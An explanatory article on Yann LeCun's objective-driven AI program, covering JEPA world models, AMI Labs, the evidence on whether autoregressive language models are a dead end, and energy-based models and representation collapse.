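# Objective-driven AI and learned world models: the research program begun at Meta's FAIR and the evidence for it

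## What is objective-driven AI, and who has pursued it?

Objective-driven AI is a design for artificial agents that predict the results of possible actions and choose the actions whose results score best against a set of objectives. The name comes from Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He developed the design at New York University and at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Since the end of 2025 he has pursued it at his start-up, AMI Labs.

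An objective-driven agent needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the present situation and an action. It also needs a cost function, a formula that gives each predicted outcome a number, low for outcomes people want and high for those they don't. The agent plans by searching for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

LeCun proposed the design as an alternative to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. He argues that agents built this way would be more capable than language models, and safer, because designers could fix part of the cost function in advance so that training could not change it. Researchers have so far built parts of the agent, mainly world models and planners that use them.

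### The basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by showing it examples and adjusting the parameters when the output is wrong. Given a photograph of a car, an untrained network might rate "plane" as a more likely label than "car". A formula called the loss measures the error. The gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, whether the loss would rise or fall, and how fast, if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more examples.

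A network with a single parameter, *w*, can show the arithmetic. Suppose *w* is 1, the network multiplies its input by *w*, and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the gradient is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient raises *w* to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. *Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, 2021) compared the procedure to walking down a mountain in fog by following the steepest slope. Each example gives only a noisy estimate of the direction, so the path wanders a little.

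Raw images are poorly suited to prediction. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, most of them unimportant. An encoder is a network that turns the photograph into a more useful, often much shorter, list of numbers called its representation (also called an embedding or latent state). Two photographs of the same cup taken a minute apart may differ in nearly every pixel because the light has changed, but a good encoder produces nearly the same representation for both. It produces a clearly different one for a photograph of the cup lying on its side.

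Teaching a network with labels such as "cup" takes human labour. Self-supervised learning avoids this work by having the network predict one part of the data from another, so the data supply the right answer. For instance, if a programmer covers the right half of a photograph of a bicycle, the network can train by predicting the missing wheel. The type of model at the centre of LeCun's program, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts a representation of the missing part rather than its pixels. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) illustrates why with a driver, who must anticipate what nearby cars will do but can ignore the exact position of every leaf on the roadside trees.

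Language models also begin with self-supervised learning. An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), choosing each in light of the text so far. After "The glass fell off the table and", it might give "broke" a probability of 0.6 and "shattered" 0.2. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

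p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A world model predicts situations instead of words. If *s* stands for the state of the world and *a* for an action, the model is a learned function *f* that estimates the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a cup stands 30 centimetres from the right-hand edge of a table, and a robot has to move it 20 centimetres to the right. The cost is the cup's distance from its target in centimetres, plus a penalty of 1,000 if the cup ends up beyond the edge. The robot's planner considers pushes of 10, 20 and 35 centimetres, and the world model predicts where each would leave the cup. The costs are 10, 0 and 1,015, so the robot carries out the 20-centimetre push. The penalty is a simple guardrail, a cost term or constraint meant to rule out harmful actions.

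The example also shows how much the plan depends on the prediction. If the table is wet and the cup slides 12 centimetres further than the model predicted, the chosen push sends it over the edge. The guardrail doesn't prevent this because the predicted position was safe.

World models are much older than LeCun's program. Engineers in control and robotics have used them for decades, and psychologists have long described human thought in similar terms. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the phrase into machine learning in 1990, and in 2018 he and David Ha trained agents to drive virtual cars inside simulations that a neural network had learned. Meta AI described LeCun's outline as combining ideas from cognitive science, neuroscience, optimal control and reinforcement learning with newer work on self-supervised learning and joint embeddings.

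### World models for control and for generating video

By 2026, "world model" had also become a commercial label for something rather different. Google's Project Genie generates interactive scenes that a user can move through (Fortune, May 2026). Overworld, a small company in Rhode Island, builds video-game worlds that adapt as a character moves around and handles objects. Its founder, Louis Castricato, told Fortune (June 2026) that the company optimises "for interaction above anything else".

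A video generator produces pictures for people to look at, so the pictures have to be convincing. A world model for control is used by a planner, which may run it thousands of times before a single movement and never display anything. The model can leave out the leaves on the trees, but it must correctly predict how a cup responds to a push, including odd pushes that no person would try, because the planner's search will cover those too. An error of three centimetres in where the cup comes to rest wouldn't bother someone watching a generated video, but it would make a robot hand miss the cup.

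The boundary is not sharp, because an interactive generator predicts the consequences of a user's actions, and a planner could in principle search through its output. The dispute is over whether this is a sensible way to build an agent. AMI Labs states on its website that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable and that generative approaches work poorly on it, which is why the company makes its predictions in representation space. Pascale Fung, one of its founders, argued in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that JEPAs have a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Both statements come from a company committed to one side, and only experiments that test both kinds of model on the same task can settle the dispute.

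### The two claims

LeCun's case for greater capability starts from what people and animals do easily. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, any 10-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt, and any house cat can plan complex actions. He argued that AI systems lacked memory, reasoning, the ability to plan at several levels of detail, and knowledge of how the world works that comes from more than text. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but maintained that they will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

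The case for objective-driven AI involves two claims. The first is that learning from video and planning with a world model will produce machines that handle the physical world well. The second, which is far stronger, is that language models cannot achieve this. A robot that succeeds with a learned world model supports the first claim but doesn't settle the second, because a system built on a language model might do as well or better.

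The safety claim appears in the same Harvard slides as a requirement that systems be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example on demonstrations of good behaviour or on people's ratings of its answers, and it makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. LeCun's agent would instead have an intrinsic cost, a part of the objective that designers fix and training cannot alter. In Meta AI's outline, this cost covers damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded limits on behaviour. Because the agent acts to minimise its total cost, it should favour actions that it expects to stay within those limits.

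Guardrails can prevent a harm only if the designers anticipated it, the world model predicts the violation, and the cost term detects it in the model's representation. High scores on ordinary tasks don't show that these conditions hold. An agent might plan well but have guardrails that fail in unfamiliar surroundings, or it might obey every limit but be too clumsy to be useful. Capability and safety therefore need separate evidence. Task performance and comparisons with rival methods can support claims about capability. Claims about safety need trials of whether the limits hold when the model is wrong or the planner searches hard for a way around them.

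### From FAIR to AMI Labs

LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to lead its new AI laboratory and kept a professorship at New York University throughout. He first outlined the program publicly on 23 February 2022, at a Meta event called Inside the Lab. In its summary of the talk, Meta AI described an agent made of six modules. It acknowledged that the training methods for several modules were still undecided and that success was not guaranteed.

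The full statement followed on 27 June 2022 in LeCun's (2022) position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and how they could learn to reason and plan. The paper is a proposal for research, and he signed it with both his university and Meta affiliations. Wollowski's (2024) slides, which summarise the paper under the same title, quote its aim of building machines that pursue "intrinsic objectives", without needing a programmer to fix their behaviour, a teacher to correct them or anyone outside to reward them.

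LeCun's names for the program changed over the next two years, but its content stayed much the same. In slides shown at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 2023, LeCun (2023) presented the architecture under the heading "Objective-Driven AI", citing the 2022 paper. By January 2024, in slides for a lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) was calling the kind of system he wanted "Advanced Machine Intelligence", which has the same initials as the "autonomous machine intelligence" in the 2022 paper's title. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun explained that he and his colleagues pronounce AMI as *ami*, French for "friend". Meta's researchers used the label for their work on world models, and LeCun kept using it after he left.

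LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in November 2025 that he was leaving. By then Meta had put its main effort into Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division it set up that June to which most of its generative models belong. Less than a month after LeCun announced his departure, according to Smith (2025), he was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $3.5 billion for his unlaunched company.

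The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, was founded in December 2025 and is headquartered in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman and also holds a chair at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Alexandre LeBrun, a French entrepreneur, is chief executive. Laurent Solly runs operations, Saining Xie is chief science officer, Fung is chief research and innovation officer, and Mike Rabbat leads the work on world models.

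AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), dated 10 March, announced a $1.03 billion funding round. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment office, co-led it, and the other backers include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Temasek. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money, or about $4.5 billion with it. The company was less than three months old and had nothing to sell, so the valuation reflected the founders' reputations and the investors' hopes for the idea.

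AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. These aims are close to the list in LeCun's 2024 slides. The company lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as applications, and describes agents that plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails". Its first announced partner is Nabla, a French company led by LeBrun that makes software for documenting medical consultations. AMI Labs does not expect to have its own product to sell for around five years.

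Its research is harder to track than FAIR's was. The company promises open publications and open-source software, but in June 2026 its updates page still listed only the launch announcement. People around LeCun have released papers, however. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described preprints from late May that gave theoretical support to the JEPA training target and also found current models brittle.

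Much of the public evidence still comes from FAIR. It released I-JEPA, a model for images, in 2023, and the video models V-JEPA in 2024 and V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. One version of V-JEPA 2 plans the movements of a robot arm. Meta published code for all three models, so outside researchers can test them. Some of the people who did this kind of work have since left FAIR. An unofficial staff list by French Tech Journal shows Matthew Muckley, a former FAIR research engineer, working on world models at AMI Labs in New York, and Willy Chung, a doctoral student who spent a year and a half at FAIR, working for the company in Paris.

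## Why did LeCun call language models a dead end, and has that held up?

LeCun objects to language models because of how they produce text and because they learn from almost nothing but text. On a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides from his Harvard lecture, he calls autoregressive language models "doomed". He had shown a slide with the same message at a debate at New York University in March 2023.

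He gave five main reasons:

- Errors pile up as an answer gets longer.
- The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token.
- It doesn't plan by searching through the consequences of possible actions.
- Text contains too little information about the physical world.
- Machines need far more practice than animals or teenagers to learn something new.

Progress since 2024 has been hard on the arguments about errors, computation and planning. LeCun's position is stronger where the physical world is concerned.

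### Compounding errors

A language model can't erase a token once it has written it. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, regardless of what came before, and that no later token can bring it back. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.01, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded on his slide that only a major redesign could fix this.

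Even if the assumptions are right, the formula sets no fixed limit on length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to ask how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success, *s*:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model that makes an error in 1 of every 100 steps has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 1 in 1,000 the figure is about 693 steps, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 6,931. Improving accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% therefore barely changes the score on a short test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

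The assumptions are doubtful too. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. The formula also assumes that every error is fatal. A student who writes a wrong line, notices it and crosses it out can still get the right answer, and a language model can do much the same by writing that its last step was wrong. The probability that matters is that a given token puts the right final answer out of reach. If eₜ stands for that probability at token *t*, given that no earlier token has already done so, then

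P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

This version always holds, but it produces exponential decay only if eₜ stays above some fixed level. If fatal errors became rarer as the answer went on, for example with eₜ = 0.01/t², the probability of success would stay above 98% however long the answer was.

eₜ is plausibly small for most tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. Grammar and neighbouring words largely determine the rest. If a 1,000-token answer had 90 tokens that depended on distant context, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others were safe, it would be right about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of error. Arbuzov and colleagues built this argument from other groups' results and haven't fitted their model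 to data.

The first results of an experiment by Sinha and colleagues were worse for language models than LeCun's formula predicts. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or recall from training. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

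The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation history at a rate they controlled. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Much larger models had the same weakness.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. The chance of failure at step *t* is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the error rate with no earlier errors and *c* is the influence of earlier errors. If *q* is 1% and *c* is 0.05, the chance of failure at step 50 is about 11%. LeCun's formula is the special case in which *c* is zero. The formula illustrates the mechanism, but its constants have not been measured.

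Sinha and colleagues did not find the effect in reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and developers train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer is correct. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers trains a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly. Another possible cause is that the software deleted the working from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Telling an ordinary model to check its answers did not completely solve the problem.

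Engineers can also correct errors from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs require 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time, discarded suspicious-looking responses, and sampled repeatedly until one move was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single response is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

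pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 0.99, the system would have about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error using a lead of three votes, and about a 99% chance using a lead of four. The real system used fairly small models with no reasoning training and made no errors in more than a million steps. But the researchers had divided the task into single moves in advance, which is rarely possible for a legal brief or a research project.

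Voting also works badly when the voters make the same mistakes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) says that when a model produces a promising proof, he asks two or three other models to find the flaw and then reads the argument critically himself. He finds their objections useful but doesn't count their agreement as proof, because their errors are not independent.

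A weaker form of the compounding-error argument survives. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves that accumulated error stays within an upper limit when each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts, as in much computer code. In free-form writing, where everything may depend on everything else, the error has a lower limit instead. A checker that can occasionally repair mistakes reduces the error. Majumdar also derives a ceiling on reliability from the information missing from a prompt. For example, nobody can be sure of writing the poem a reader wanted if the reader hasn't described it. This ceiling applies to every kind of model, so it gives no reason to prefer LeCun's.

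### Fixed computation and planning

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A network with 100 layers uses all 100 for each token, whether the user asks "What is 2 + 2?" or requests a new theorem. LeCun argued that this makes the models weak at reasoning, since hard problems should take more computation than easy ones.

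He was right about single tokens. When Sinha and colleagues made models answer immediately, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not reliably handle more than six lookups and additions. But a model that writes out its working uses the result of each stage as input to the next. With 5,000 tokens of working, the 100-layer network has up to 500,000 stages in sequence. R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy. The task exaggerates the depth of the reasoning somewhat, because a computer could in principle add the numbers in parallel. Still, harder questions can get more computation without any change to the layers. (Some newer models do the extra computation without writing words.)

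LeCun's deeper objection is that language models "certainly can't plan", as he put it bluntly in the Fridman interview. A person who has to get a sofa through a narrow doorway can work out how by imagining it tilted, upright and turned on its side before lifting it, even if they have never seen that sofa or doorway. LeCun told James Manyika of Google that a language model must instead be trained for every situation it may meet, because a "pure" one does no search (LeCun and Manyika).

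However, reasoning models do something that looks a good deal like planning. They write down an approach, find a problem with it and try another. Software agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, often don't need to predict consequences, because they can make a change, run the tests, read the error message and undo the change if it was bad. This trial and error works very well in place of a world model when a failed attempt takes only a few seconds, but poorly when a robot is carrying a glass of water or a doctor is choosing a drug. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for actions that can't be undone.

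### A child's eyes and the text of the internet

LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model with a small child. His 2024 slides put the training text of a large model at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that two million fibres in the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes a second, which gives

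16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures the child has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as the model has received from text.

*Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate that the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of LeCun's figure. LeCun now uses the lower figure. In an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) at the end of November, he also raised his estimate of the training text to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. Both the child and the model now come out at about 100 terabytes, because the tenfold cut in visual data and the fivefold increase in text cancel the child's earlier fiftyfold advantage.

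LeCun concluded from the new numbers, as he had from the old, that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But byte count is a poor measure of how much can be learned from data, because most of what the eye receives barely changes from one moment to the next, while a page of physics summarizes centuries of observation in a few kilobytes. Children born blind receive no visual data and still grow up intelligent, although LeCun points out that touch has a similar bandwidth.

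LeCun's better argument is about the kind of information that text leaves out. People seldom write down how far a full cup tips before it spills or how a wet plate feels when it starts to slip, because every reader already knows. LeCun told Fridman that language relies on this shared experience, which language models lack. At the Paris conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina). This claim doesn't depend on counting bytes.

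But many current models train on images and video as well as text. Developers typically cut the images into small squares, turn the squares into something like words and train the model to predict what comes next. LeCun told Manyika that this "doesn't work that well". That is AMI Labs' objection to generative models, and it doesn't depend on the size of the internet.

### The predictions and the record

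LeCun's 2024 slides list things that autoregressive language models are "not good for", including reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators. The list was a fair, if harsh, description of the models of March 2024, but a poor guide to what later models could do.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Under LeCun's formula, a model with a 1% error rate per token would reach even odds of failure after 69 tokens, about a short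 paragraph. METR's results come largely from software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and its measure allows a model to fail half the time. Even so, the results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models inevitably go astray in long answers.

Software agents have also done long jobs outside the laboratory. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Such work requires constant use of tools, which is on LeCun's list.

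The change in mathematics has been even more striking. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with the help of AI. In the same month OpenAI released AI solutions to two of the largest open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One of these proofs also passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

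LeCun has adjusted his position. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works extremely well for predictable sequences, including code and mathematics (Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said the same day that current AI only replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, and that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. He had written in his Harvard slides that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and were not controllable.

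Mathematics and software plausibly came first because, as LeCun pointed out to Manyika, a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own attempts and learn from them. Most other answers need a person to judge them. Majumdar found a similar divide in published test scores. On mathematics tests that no longer separated the leading models, the best scores were close to perfect, but on most writing tests the leading models had similar scores well below the maximum. The explanation is convincing, but LeCun's 2024 list made no exception for mathematics.

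### Robots, cars and slow learning

In Seoul, LeCun returned to his two remaining examples, the 10-year-old and the teenage driver from his 2024 slides. He said that robots still can't match the child and that no car has reached level 5, where it could drive itself anywhere a person can. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports that he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that still struggle with household chores. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa.

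These examples have held up far better than his list of intellectual weaknesses, but they don't show that language models are the obstacle. Robots also need good hands, touch sensors and recordings of physical work, which companies can't download the way they downloaded the text of the internet. No robot built on a JEPA can do a 10-year-old's chores either, so these failures aren't a reason to abandon one approach over another.

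The comparison with teenagers also needs some care, because a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 17 years watching objects move, judging distances and riding in cars. A fair comparison would treat a machine's earlier training as the equivalent of those years. Once trained, a language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

Even so, people learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the words that language models use. A 17-year-old who had spent eight hours a day reading since birth would have read about one ten-thousandth of the text in LeCun's 2024 example. This suggests that better ways of learning exist, but it doesn't show that the present way must stop working, as long as developers can find or generate enough data.

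LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who works with him on self-supervised learning, posted a study with more direct evidence on 29 October 2026. They say that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). This is relevant to the argument about text, but a better internal picture doesn't necessarily mean better performance in a kitchen or on a road. LeCun also has a company that depends on the answer, so replications by other groups would be very valuable.

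LeCun's view has some support from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues in a paper cited by IT之家 that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy thinks AI systems should develop physical intuition in simulated environments before they derive formulas or write code. The mathematical results of 2026 make his claim about creative leaps look doubtful, but he could still be right about physical intuition.

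The two camps have started to borrow from each other. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed in Seoul that factory robots should combine a world model with a vision-language-action model (김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and written instructions and produces movements, and engineers usually build it on top of a language model that can process images. In Garrido's proposal, it chooses movements quickly while the world model predicts their results. He cited research in which a robot succeeded at 70% of its tasks, which is encouraging for a laboratory but far too low for a production line. His proposal fits poorly with the idea that language models are a dead end, since one of the two parts of the robot's controller may be built on a language model.

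### "No longer pure LLMs"

LeCun's reply to much of this record is that some systems are "no longer pure LLMs". He told Manyika that these systems reason by producing many candidate answers, which a separate network rates so that the system can pick the best. They now have the search and evaluation he had said were missing.

The reply is partly convincing. A system that generates a thousand proofs and keeps the one that passes a checker does more than predict the next word, because it searches for an output that meets an objective. This is close to what LeCun recommended. Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle-solver is a clear example, since an ordinary program divided the task, collected the votes and kept track of the discs. The language model would have failed long before the millionth move on its own.

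But the reply doesn't cover reasoning models such as R1. R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, is still autoregressive, and needs no separate network to rate its answers while it works. Further training changed its parameters and took it from a handful of steps to more than 100 on Sinha and colleagues' task, without the major redesign that LeCun had said was the only way to fix compounding errors. The training method was reinforcement learning. In his Harvard slides, LeCun had advised researchers to abandon it in favour of planning with a model, except to correct the model or the critic when a plan goes wrong.

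LeCun's criticisms of language models' reasoning largely hold for networks that have only learned to imitate text and that answer without working through the problem first. Few developers now rely on such networks for difficult work. His predictions about mathematics, planning and long tasks were wrong for the autoregressive models people use in 2026, which have reasoning training and tools. Defending his claim by narrowing the definition of "language model" afterwards removes most of its practical importance, because investors and governments want to know what the systems on sale can do.

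His claim about the physical world doesn't depend on the definition. A language model with tools can test a program repeatedly, but a household robot that breaks a glass can't try again with the same one. LeCun's case now rests on whether a learned world model can predict what will happen to the glass well enough for the robot to avoid breaking it on the first try.

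## What did energy-based models and earlier self-supervised learning contribute?

A world model has to allow for several possible futures, and a network trained to predict a single one does this badly. Suppose a ball rolls one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right the other half. A network that always predicts "right" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Predicting the middle always gives an error of 1, so the network learns to predict the middle, where the ball never ends up. The same averaging blurs predicted video, as LeCun (2017) pointed out in slides from that January.

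Language models represent uncertainty about the next token by giving every token in the vocabulary its own probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore used energy-based models, which score proposed answers instead of producing one. He and his colleagues had set out this framework by 2006. The framework and FAIR's later work on self-supervised learning shaped how his program represents uncertainty and trains encoders.

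### Energy functions

An energy function takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and returns a single number, F(x, y), which is low when the two are compatible and high when they aren't. For instance, *x* might be a video clip and *y* a proposed continuation. To get an answer from the model, a computer searches for the *y* with the lowest energy:

y* = argmin_y F(x, y)

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) defines inference as the search for the *y* with the lowest energy. If *y* is one of six labels for a photograph, the computer can try them all. If *y* is an image, the computer can start with a guess and repeatedly change it in the direction that lowers the energy.

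Several answers can have equally low energy. If F(x, y) = (y² − x)² and x is 4, then y = 2 and y = −2 both have an energy of 0, while their average, y = 0, has an energy of 16. LeCun and colleagues gave the example of a robot that can get around an obstacle equally well on the left or the right.

The energy is easy to confuse with the loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the loss, while inference keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the answer to minimise the energy.

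Sometimes the fit between *x* and *y* depends on something that *x* doesn't reveal. In an example from LeCun's 2022 position paper, *x* shows a car approaching a fork in the road and *y* shows it a few seconds later. A latent variable, *z*, stands for the branch the driver took. The model calculates an energy for each branch and keeps the lower one:

F(x, y) = min_z E(x, y, z)

Suppose the model predicts that the car will be 5 metres left of centre if it takes the left branch and 5 metres right of centre if it takes the right, and that E is the squared error. A car 4 metres right of centre has an energy of 81 for the left branch and 1 for the right, so F is 1. A car at the average of the two predicted positions, among the trees between the roads, has an energy of 25 for either branch, so F is 25, which correctly makes the average a worse answer.

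The training data need not include the value of *z*. The 2006 tutorial describes a face detector in which *z* is the position of the face in a large photograph. The detector finds the face by scoring many small windows of the photograph and choosing the one with the lowest energy.

### What is lost without probabilities

A standard formula turns energies into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / Σ exp(−βF(x, y′))

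The sum runs over every possible answer y′, and β is a positive constant that controls how much more probable low-energy answers are than high-energy ones. If β is 1 and three answers have energies of 0, 1 and 3, their probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Dividing by the sum, called normalisation, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The sum is easy to calculate for three labels and manageable for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but infeasible for images. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph can take 256 values, the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits. LeCun and colleagues wrote on a slide in August 2006, "There are too many bad answers!" For some energy functions with continuous answers, the total is infinite, so the formula gives no probabilities.

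An energy-based model that isn't normalised doesn't require a sum over all possible answers, so designers can use almost any network as the energy function. Unnormalised energies are enough for a decision such as which way to steer, because the right answer only needs a lower energy than the others. LeCun argued in 2021 that the usual way of training probability models pushes the energy around the data towards "an infinitely deep and infinitely narrow canyon". A search that starts outside the canyon has no slope to follow. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the energy smooth, but LeCun asked why anyone would then bother with probabilities.

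Energies have no fixed unit. Doubling them all leaves the best answer unchanged, so engineers can't simply add or compare the energies of two separately trained models. Energies alone don't determine risk either. Suppose a model gives "harmless" an energy of 2 for a patient's mole and "cancer" an energy of 3. The model picks "harmless" because its energy is lower, but the chance of cancer depends on β, the constant used to convert energies into probabilities. It is 27% if β is 1 and 0.7% if β is 5. LeCun and colleagues accepted that a system needs probabilities when its output goes to a human decision-maker or to another, separately built system.

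An agent may also need probabilities. According to LeCun's 2024 slides, a planner can prepare for the worst case or the average case. To average over possible outcomes, it needs to know how likely each value of *z* is.

### Collapse

Training should lower the energy of pairs that belong together, such as a clip and its real continuation. If training does only that, the model can end up giving every pair low energy, which leaves it unable to tell which pairs match.

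A very simple model has two encoders, one that multiplies *x* by *a* and one that multiplies *y* by *b*. Its energy is the squared difference between their outputs, (ax − by)². Suppose the training pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, every training pair has an energy of zero, and a wrong pair such as (1, 5) has an energy of 9. But with *a* = *b* = 0, every pair has an energy of zero, right or wrong. If the loss is just the total energy of the training pairs, both solutions minimize it. Halving *a* and *b* also cuts every energy to a quarter, so shrinking them always reduces the loss unless it is already zero.

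This failure is called collapse. An image encoder has collapsed completely if it gives a cup, a bicycle and everything else the same representation.

In 2006, LeCun and colleagues produced a collapse in a small experiment, training two models on 200 pairs in which *y* was the square of *x*. One model predicted *y* from *x* and used the size of its error as the energy. This worked because, for any *x*, the energy rises on both sides of the prediction, so moving the prediction to the right answer also raises the energy of wrong answers. The other model passed *x* and *y* through separate small networks and used the distance between the two outputs as the energy. After nine passes through the data, this model had collapsed, with an energy of practically zero everywhere. It learned properly once the researchers used a loss that also raised the energy of wrong answers.

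### Contrastive and regularised training

Contrastive methods raise the energy of chosen wrong answers. If ŷ is a wrong answer and *m* is the gap the designers want, one simple loss is

L = max(0, m + F(x, y) − F(x, ŷ))

Suppose *m* is 1, the right answer has an energy of 0.2 and the wrong one has an energy of 0.5. The loss is then 0.7, and it reaches zero only when the wrong answer's energy is at least 1 higher than the right one's. A collapsed model, which assigns zero energy to every answer, has a loss of 1, so collapse no longer minimizes the loss.

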